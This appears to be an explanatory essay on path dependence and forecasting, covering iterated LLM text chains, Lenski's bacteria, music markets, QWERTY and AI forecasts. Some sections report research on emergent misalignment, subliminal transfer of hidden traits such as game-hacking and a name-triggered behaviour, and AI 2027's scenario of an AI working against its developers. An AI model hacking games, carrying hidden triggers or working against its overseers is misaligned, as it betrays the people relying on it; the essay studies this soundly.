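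For example, one starting text was an angry message from a veteran to someone he accused of lying about him and sneering at his service in Vietnam. Fifty rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5 turned it into a calmer message that still ended the friendship, while 50 rounds of continuation turned it into a tribute to a dead friend.

The direction of change also depended on the model, as texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. Results from a single step could be misleading. For one starting text, Mistral-7B's versions were less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first but much more toxic after nine steps. When two models took turns, the attractor was often, but not always, between the attractors each model had alone.

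Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. However, their method fits a straight line, which can have only one attractor, so it can't detect two basins of attraction. Some cases may have had two, because the positivity of texts from both Llama models clustered around two different values.

They also used the first 10 steps to predict the results after 50, and the predictions matched well when judged by eye. This is encouraging for forecasters, but some chains changed abruptly. In one, Mistral-7B went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single step, though the main analysis removed these hashtags. Every copy had the same weights, so the experiment tests how texts change when the learner stays fixed, a setup much like the one in the theorem about Bayesian learners.

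### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can change far more of the next model's behaviour than the training data seem to cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took models that had already had safety training and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on a small, specialised dataset of insecure code. Afterwards the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the unrelated questions included open-ended ones about power, harm and society.

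Later studies reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest size of a small trained addition to a model's unchanged original weights, can cause it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity to favour honesty lowered the rate, but only to between 20% and 25%.

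A small dataset can therefore have a large effect, but the details of training may matter less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice using several learning schedules, which control how quickly the weights change at each stage. Among runs that learned the advice equally well, they found no substantial difference in alignment. This suggests that different ways of training on the same data lead to much the same result, although they tested only one model and one dataset.

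It is harder to tell in advance which data will cause the problem. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even those with the most upvotes caused some. Harmlessness scores (higher is better) also ranged from 73 to 99 on different questions. The model's internal activity while reading the questions before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. So a forecaster with access to the model could have predicted some of this variation, but not most of it.

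### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Filtering training data assumes that a person or a program can recognise what is wrong with it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case where this assumption fails, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
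2. They remove every response that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining numbers, without telling it about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the student often acquired the teacher's preference when both came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. Their explanation is that training on a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher, even if the output is unrelated to the preference.

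The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that always tried to hack a chess game it could not otherwise win. Students trained on its number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of these prompts and never for prompts with men's names, although it had seen neither names nor French in training. In both cases, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which carry more information than the text alone.

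Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappears when training changes all the weights. It also depends on the prompt. When a Qwen student was given the same system prompt in training and testing, it named wolves in up to 50% of answers. Without that prompt in the test, the figure was about 13%, close to the 9% before training. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a preference can pass to a student when training changes all its weights, at least in a much smaller model.

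Studies of transfer between model families also disagree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in only a few per cent, but it had never named cats in 1,000 answers before training. Transfer between families therefore seems to occur in some cases, but much more weakly than within a family.

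These experiments cover only one round, and the students usually acquire less of the trait than their teachers have. If that happened in every round, the trait would soon fade. However, a tendency that raised test scores, as cheating might, could survive because developers would keep choosing the models that had it. Whether hidden traits matter in the long run also depends on how laboratories build successors, because the transfer is strongest when they fine-tune each one from the same base model.

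### How much the random seed matters

Two models with the same design and training text can still differ because of their random seeds. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as a model's starting weights or the order of its training data. Tang and colleagues used versions of a small model called Pythia to test how much these choices affect subliminal learning. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did. The comparison students had a teacher with no such preference.

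| Difference between teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise in preference among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 points |

Changing only the seeds thus removed most of the effect on average, but there were some large exceptions. In one run where both the starting weights and the data order differed, the student's preference still rose by 61 points. The percentages also cover many different training settings, so they don't give the odds for any particular one.

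Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the teacher's number sequences affected the result much more than the seed used to train the student. The same teacher could therefore pass on its preference strongly with one random set of numbers and weakly with another.

Someone who measured only capability could miss these differences. Kwok and colleagues found that networks could reach similar performance with very different weights, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that such networks may respond differently to the same training. One model can also pass a preference to another much more strongly than the other can pass it back.

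## Evidence from repeated runs in biology and markets

Researchers can measure the effect of a random seed by training the same model many times and comparing the results. History usually runs only once, and we can't tell from a single outcome whether it was inevitable or whether different early events would have changed it. The best evidence for path dependence therefore comes from the few cases in which someone started the same process several times and kept the runs separate.

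A few runs give only rough odds. If twelve runs all end alike, the chance that a thirteenth would end differently could be as high as 22%, because at that rate, twelve runs would still all end alike about 5% of the time. If one of the twelve ends differently, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of that outcome is 0.2% to 38%.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

The longest experiment of this kind began in 1988, when the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews the results after more than 65,000 generations. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and then run out of food. Every 500 generations, or about 75 days,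 the researchers freeze a sample that they can later revive.

The populations never mix, and the researchers keep their conditions as alike as they can. Differences between the populations therefore come almost entirely from chance: which mutations occur, in what order, and which survive the daily transfer.

The researchers measure fitness by letting evolved bacteria compete with the original strain. In all twelve populations, fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. *Endless Adaptations*, a page on the LTEE website, explains that a power law, which slows down but has no upper limit, fits these measurements better than a curve that levels off. According to National Geographic, a power law fitted only to the first 20,000 generations accurately predicted fitness over the next 30,000. This is a rare successful long-range forecast, although the environment stayed the same.

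Other features were less repeatable. The table combines the review's findings with those of Blount's (2011) doctoral thesis from Lenski's laboratory, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*.

| Change | Populations |
|---|---|
| Higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells | 12 of 12 |
| Loss of the ability to feed on the sugar ribose | 12 of 12 |
| More tightly coiled DNA | 10 of 12 |
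| Much higher mutation rate | 6 of 12 |
| Ability to feed on citrate in oxygen | 1 of 12 |

The same genes often mutated in several populations, but rarely at the same point, and no two populations accumulated the same full set of mutations.

After 2,000 generations on glucose, the populations had become almost equally good at growing on it, but the variation between them was a hundred times larger on two other sugars, maltose and lactose. The researchers then took a clone from each population, founded three new populations from it, and let them evolve on maltose for 1,000 generations. Their fitness on maltose quickly converged, so selection could erase these differences once they affected survival.

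### The population that learned to eat citrate

The flasks also contain about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists use this trait to help identify the species. Shortly before generation 31,500, after about 15 years, some bacteria in one population began to use a little citrate. Soon after generation 33,000, descendants that used it well had taken over most of the population, which grew several-fold.

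Someone who had kept only one of the twelve flasks would probably have missed this and might have concluded that it could not happen or, if they had kept the right flask, might have thought it inevitable. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that the ability has not arisen again in another 20 years of the experiment.

The ability might have required only a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it might have depended on earlier mutations that this population happened to have. To find out, Zachary Blount, then Lenski's student, and his colleagues revived frozen bacteria from 16 points in the population's history, let them evolve again in thousands of replays, and looked for new citrate users. If one rare mutation was enough, these should have appeared equally often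 from every starting point.

Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the original strain, or among another 9 trillion from 60 clones sampled in the first 15,000 generations. Citrate users appeared only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later, and were rare even then. A change in the first 20,000 generations had therefore made the ability easier to acquire, more than 10,000 generations before it appeared in the original population.

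The population did not progress steadily towards using citrate. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted a copy of the first citrate mutation into the original strain and 23 later ones from the same population. The mutation raised the original strain's fitness by about 1%, a barely detectable effect. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 later strains, cutting fitness by more than 20% in five of them. In the strain where it arose, the mutation gave an advantage of about 2%.

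An early citrate user would have had a slight advantage, but bacteria with better mutations for using glucose would have outcompeted it. Some of the mutations that then spread made citrate use harmful. Further mutations reversed this, and by then adaptation to glucose had slowed enough for weak citrate users to survive until they improved. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies one mutation that helped them survive. It helped the bacteria grow on acetate, but became harmful once they were good at using citrate. A forecaster looking for progress towards citrate use would have seen little, because the enabling mutations spread for other reasons.

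The role of chance also depends on what the environment selects for. Blount and colleagues mention a later study in which *E. coli* acquired the ability to use citrate under prolonged and intense selection for it. In Lenski's flasks, the early steps gained no selective advantage from bringing the bacteria closer to using citrate.

A replay in another of the twelve populations had a more predictable result. Two lineages had competed early on, and the one that was less fit at the time eventually won. When researchers restarted the competition, the same lineage tended to win again because it was more likely to produce large beneficial mutations. A forecaster who ranked the lineages by their early fitness would have picked the loser.

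### Gould, Conway Morris and the tape of life

These experiments address a dispute that began with a thought experiment in the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it run again, and he doubted that anything like human beings would evolve a second time. He sometimes described the replay as starting from exactly the same conditions and sometimes as starting with a tiny change. Blount and colleagues treat these as two aspects of path dependence, since chance can make runs diverge at the start or at any later time.

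Gould thought that small events could send evolution almost anywhere. Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. He wrote in 2003 that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* recounts his comparison of evolution to a drop of water, which gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean. Conway Morris believes that evolution has a small number of attractors with broad basins.

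Conway Morris's main evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. Sabre teeth, for example, evolved at least three times among carnivores and once each in two other groups of mammals. But biologists notice convergence after the fact, and seldom know how many other lineages faced the same conditions without evolving the feature. Five cases would suggest that sabre teeth were almost inevitable if only six lineages had faced those conditions, but not if 500 had.

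Blount and colleagues also point out that many successful designs evolved only once, including elephants, octopuses and chameleons. New Zealand, which had no native land mammals apart from bats, ended up with flightless parrots and giant snails instead of copies of the animals found elsewhere. Even lineages that live in the same way can evolve different solutions to the same problem. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak and long tongue, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger.

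It can also be hard to say whether two outcomes are the same. Birds and bats both fly, but their wings are built differently, so a prediction of flight would be right about both, while a prediction of feathers would be right only about birds.

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species to see how often replays of evolution give similar results. Populations with the same ancestor usually evolved in similar ways, especially in overall fitness, and differed more in their physical traits and genes. Populations that had been apart for longer, or had adapted to less similar environments, were less likely to converge when researchers moved them to the same environment. The studies were too varied to combine in a formal statistical analysis, and nearly all of them were short compared with Lenski's.

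Biologists often explain the pattern with an imaginary landscape in which each point represents a set of genes and its height represents their fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill, so each peak is an attractor, and a smooth landscape has only one peak. But researchers usually infer the landscape's shape from the outcomes it is supposed to explain, so calling it smooth because all the runs ended the same way does not help predict the next experiment.

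An outcome can be predictable even if it depends on earlier events. For example, if mutation B is useful only after mutation A, but A occurs in every population, B may occur in every population too. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports strong similarity between populations and many mutations that depend on earlier ones in this way.

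### Eight versions of the same music chart

Researchers can also create parallel histories with human participants. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) investigated why hit songs are so much more successful than others when experts are so bad at predicting them. They set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults. Participants chose which songs to play, rated each one they heard, and could then download it for free.

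The researchers assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where participants also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. The researchers ran two experiments, each with about 1,400 people in the independent group and 700 in each world. In one, the songs appeared in a random arrangement. In the other, the worlds showed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

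The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song has nearly all the downloads. They measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all songs and all pairs of worlds. For example, if a song had 4% of the downloads in one world and 1% in another, the difference was three percentage points.

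In both experiments, success was more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so the extra variation was not just due to who happened to be in each group. Both effects were larger when the most popular songs were listed at the top.

Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity in the independent group as a measure of its quality. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a 2007 *New York Times* article, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro. The song came 26th out of 48 in the independent group, but first in one world and 40th in another.

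Participants within each world appeared to agree more about which songs were good than participants who chose alone. Comparing the eight worlds shows that explaining one world's hits by their musical qualities would have been partly wrong, though someone who saw only that world could easily have done so. It also shows that more information about the songs or the listeners would not have been enough to predict the chart.

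Comparisons between the two experiments are weaker evidence than comparisons within each one. Moving a song to the top of a list both shows that it is popular and makes it easier to find, and people may have responded to either. The participants also differed, with 36% female in the first experiment and 74% in the second. But Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results with a very different pool of participants, so the basic effect does not seem to depend on one audience.

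In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* tested the effect of false information about popularity by inverting the song chart, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs tended to recover, which suggests that a large enough difference in quality can overcome a false ranking.

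### Pólya's urn

Pólya's urn, a process named after the mathematician George Pólya, shows how a run can settle down without heading for any particular result. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each draw makes the colour drawn more likely next time.

The chance of drawing red, red and then blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The chance of blue, red and red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The order makes no difference, and there are three possible orders, so the chance of exactly two reds in three draws is 3/12, or 1/4. The chances of no reds, one red and three reds are each 1/4 as well. After n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n has the same chance, 1/(n + 1).

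The share of red balls therefore settles in every run (strictly, with probability 1), but its limit is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. One urn might settle at 23% red and another at 81%. Someone who watched only the first urn might think something about it favoured 23%.

The early draws matter most. The first draw moves the share of red to either 2/3 or 1/3, while the hundredth can change it by only about one percentage point. The best forecast of the final share is always the current share, with a typical error of 29 percentage points at the start. If the urn is still half red, the error falls to 14 points after 10 draws, 5 after 100, and 1.6 after 1,000. The forecast improves only because the draws are already settling the outcome, and knowing the rule perfectly from the beginning doesn't help.

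In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur used processes like this to study competition between technologies. A technology may become more attractive as more people use it, for instance because producers gain experience or users can exchange files. Economists call this increasing returns. If popular technologies attract new users more than in proportion to their share, the market ends with one winner instead of settling at an arbitrary division.

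The table compares three versions of the urn. The chance of drawing each of the two colours is proportional to the square root of its share in the first, to the share itself in the second, and to the square of its share in the third.

| The chance of each colour depends on | Chance of red at a 60% share | At an 80% share | Where the share of red ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of its share | 55% | 67% | Always 50% |
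| Its share (Pólya's urn) | 60% | 80% | Anywhere from 0 to 100% |
| Square of its share | 69% | 94% | 0 or 100% |

With square roots, the leading colour gains less than its share, so 50% is the only attractor and every run returns to it. With squares, the leader gains more than its share, and 0 and 100% are both attractors. A forecaster could then be confident that one colour will take over, but could give each colour only an even chance of doing so.

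Arthur also showed how this could happen when people have different tastes. Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A by 2 points, half prefer B by 2 points, and each earlier buyer of a technology makes it 0.1 points more attractive. Buyers arrive in random order and at first choose the one they like. Once one technology is 21 buyers ahead, its lead makes it 2.1 points more attractive, so every later buyer chooses it, including those who would otherwise prefer the other. This happens after 441 buyers on average, and chance alone decides which technology wins. Arthur pointed out that the losing technology might have improved more with use and been better in the long run.

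### Whether QWERTY won by accident

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known real-world example in 1985. Remington began selling typewriters with an early form of the QWERTY layout in the 1870s. On David's account, the layout's designer had arranged the letters partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. By the time jamming was no longer a problem, switching would have been too expensive for anyone to do alone.

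August Dvorak patented a rival to the QWERTY layout in 1936. David cited wartime US Navy trials which found that typists retrained on it would make up the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work. If that finding was correct, early events had left the world with an inferior keyboard.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). They found that the Navy's report had treated the two groups of typists differently, and they presented evidence that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had been involved in the trials. In a 1956 study for the US government, ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on Dvorak's layout. With further practice, they improved more slowly than a comparison group that practised on QWERTY. Other studies suggested that Dvorak's layout was at most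 a little faster. Liebowitz and Margolis also found that QWERTY had faced far more competition in its early years than David's story implied.

Liebowitz and Margolis's rebuttal undermines the claim that the market chose badly. It does not show that QWERTY was bound to win, because an equally good layout might have won if different events had come first. In later work, they distinguished early events that only determine which of several good options wins from those that leave people with an avoidable mistake. David had to show both that an early accident decided the outcome and that people were worse off as a result, and his evidence for the second point was poor.

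The typewriter market developed only once, so nobody can check how often other keyboard layouts would have won. Germany uses QWERTZ and France uses AZERTY, so some details could clearly have been different, but both are variants of QWERTY and hardly count as independent runs. The claim that today's dominant AI designs are a historical accident has the same problem. It needs evidence that an alternative could have won, and a separate test of whether that alternative would have been better.

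### Runs that can change their own rules

In both experiments, overall patterns were more repeatable than particular innovations or winners. Twelve bacterial populations became fitter along similar curves, but only one evolved the ability to use citrate. Eight music charts became more unequal, but different songs reached the top. By analogy, it should be easier to predict how capable AI systems become than which design or laboratory prevails.

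The analogy is less useful if a single innovation can change the whole process. The citrate users made their population several times larger and altered the chemistry of their flask, so a forecast of population size based on the other eleven populations would have been badly wrong. A discovery that only one laboratory makes could likewise affect who gains control, even if average capability follows a smooth curve.

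Unlike bacteria or song charts, a self-improving AI might redesign the process that changes it, including both how new versions arise and the tests that select them. The closest parallel in Lenski's experiment is that mutation rates rose in half of the populations, so new variants appeared faster. But the researchers still decided how much glucose the bacteria received and how often to dilute them, which determined what counted as success. When Salganik and colleagues changed how songs were selected by moving the most popular ones to the top, the charts became harder to predict even though the songs were the same.

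AI developers also differ from bacteria because they deliberately look for particular abilities, which could make some innovations more repeatable, as strong selection did for citrate use. But laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and copy methods that seem to work, whereas Lenski's flasks and the eight music worlds were isolated from one another. Laboratories that reach the same design are therefore more like listeners in one music world than like separate worlds, so their agreement is weak evidence that the design was inevitable.

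## How long-range and AI forecasts have scored

Another way to judge how far ahead people can predict is to count how many old forecasts came true. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried this with forecasts of ten years or more and found he could learn little from them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but nobody defined a high-IQ machine. Precise forecasts are easier to check. In 1972 somebody predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual level was about 370. But even a precise forecast becomes hard to check if people stop collecting the figures it refers to.

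Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each, but overconfident if they were 90% confident. A high score may also only mean that the questions were easy, unless the forecasts are compared with a simple method such as extending the current trend. Good's missed forecast did include a date and a rough probability, but he put the probability only above one half, so one miss is weak evidence about his judgement.

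### Forecasts over 25 years

Some of the best evidence comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock put to experts in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. The questions were about which countries openly possess nuclear weapons and where national borders lie, both of which change slowly. Forecasters gave the probability of each change within 5, 10 and 25 years.

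The Brier score is the square of the gap between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The table shows average scores across the three periods. The last column shows the scores of an imaginary forecaster who gave every question a probability equal to the average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

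| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Average rate for every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat other well-educated forecasters on their own subject. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors about borders grew 2.5 times as fast as errors about proliferation. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy on both subjects, especially for forecasts 25 years ahead.

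The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Only three countries on the nuclear list changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Tetlock and colleagues say they deliberately chose easy questions and that the period was placid. Their result shows that some forecasts can remain useful for 25 years when the subject changes slowly and specialists understand its causes, but recursive self-improvement meets neither condition.

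### Early predictions of human-level AI

AI forecasters had a poor reputation long before language models. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions, dating back to the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

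Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular explanation that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* later found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted time until AI arrives. It also found that people who make public statements about AI predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, so a collection of published predictions overrepresents people who expect AI early.

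Most of the 95 predicted dates had not yet arrived in 2012, so the analysis measured disagreement more than accuracy. If predictions are decades apart, most of them must be badly wrong, but one group could still be right. The better reason for doubt was that AI experts had almost no feedback to learn from. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work and money, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which they don't. Forecasters who extend a trend in AI assume that progress will remain the steady kind.

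### AI forecasts that have come due

Forecasters now get more feedback, because they make precise predictions about how AI systems will score on tests a year or two later. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes an early series of these forecasts, which included MATH, a set of contest mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. In the first round, forecasters underestimated progress so badly that the results fell in the far tail of their predicted ranges.

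The same thing happened in a larger exercise, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included specialists in particular risks and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what AI systems actually achieved.

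| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four mistakes are not independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong about all four. The forecasters did not underestimate every technology. The specialists' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

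Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, most of them recruited through social media and an AI newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
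| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the SWE-bench Verified score to 72% and the FrontierMath score to 24% before some participants answered. The test forecasts were mostly close, but the revenue forecast was too low by almost half. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had expected slightly too much progress on tests and far too little revenue, whereas AI enthusiasts are usually accused of the opposite mistake.

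The overestimate for SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect a fault in the test. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject some correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only about 84%, which is below the 88% forecast.

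Experts outside this enthusiastic group may still expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, and its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes from recent test results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Accurate forecasts of test scores do not show who is right about the longer run. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about future test scores but disagree by decades about when AI will transform the world, because they disagree about how much the tests matter. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued for timelines of several decades, says high scores are a poor guide to real-world usefulness.

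### How AI 2027 reached its dates

*AI 2027* forecasts both self-improvement and the progress leading up to it. The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It is a story told in stages, with numbers that readers can check.

Kokotajlo's 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like* forecast the next five years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it was right about nearly everything. The exceptions include American restrictions on chip exports to China, which it predicted for mid-2024 but which came in late 2022, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so this assessment is not independent.

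In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but it provides specific claims to examine. The dates roughly followed Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing.

In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. These systems take over all its coding early in 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of the year. That autumn, researchers find evidence that the newest system is working against them, and a committee must decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds systems it can monitor better,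 and a small group of people remains in control. The story is an extreme case of path dependence because the two endings share the same history up to the committee's decision.

The most detailed criticism concerned the dates. The team's timeline model relied partly on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete. One of its main curves made each doubling of the horizon take 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon would become infinite in ten times the time the first doubling took. In June 2025 the blogger titotal argued, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, that the data provided little support for this curve. Titotal also pointed out that a graph the team had shared did not match the model.

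The starting point has surprisingly little effect on the forecast date when each doubling is faster than the last, as on this curve. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and the target is a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. Reaching it takes about 32 months from a starting horizon of one hour and about 45 months from one minute, so a starting horizon sixty times shorter delays the result by only 13 months. With steady exponential growth, the delay would be about 35 months. The forecast therefore depends less on the measured starting horizon and more on the assumption that doublings get faster.

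Lifland accepted the point about the graph, corrected some other faults, and defended the shape of the curve. He argued that a system capable of month-long tasks needs few new skills to handle two-month ones, and that a system better than people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. These are reasons to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but they don't show that the steepening had begun by 2025 or that 10% per doubling was the right amount. The AI Futures Project released a substantially revised model in December 2025.

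### The grade for 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo assess their own team's forecasts. They estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario.

Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months late. SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The story had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. (If OpenAI's audit is right, 85% was slightly more than the test could register.)

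The overall figure depends on how one combines the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected. If each prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider computing power a less central measure of progress, so they preferred to average by category, which gives 58% to 66%.

The faulty graph also affected the forecast's grade. In METR's measurements, the time horizon grew at 66% of the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 104% of the pace of a typical curve the model actually produced. The forecast therefore looks about 50% too fast if judged by the graph, but almost exactly right if judged by the model's typical output.

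The forecast of AI's contribution to research also scored low. The team published *AI 2027* before METR reported its trial in which software developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The team later decided that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than it had thought. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the graders say the low score comes mainly from this correction and does not mean that AI's contribution grew slowly.

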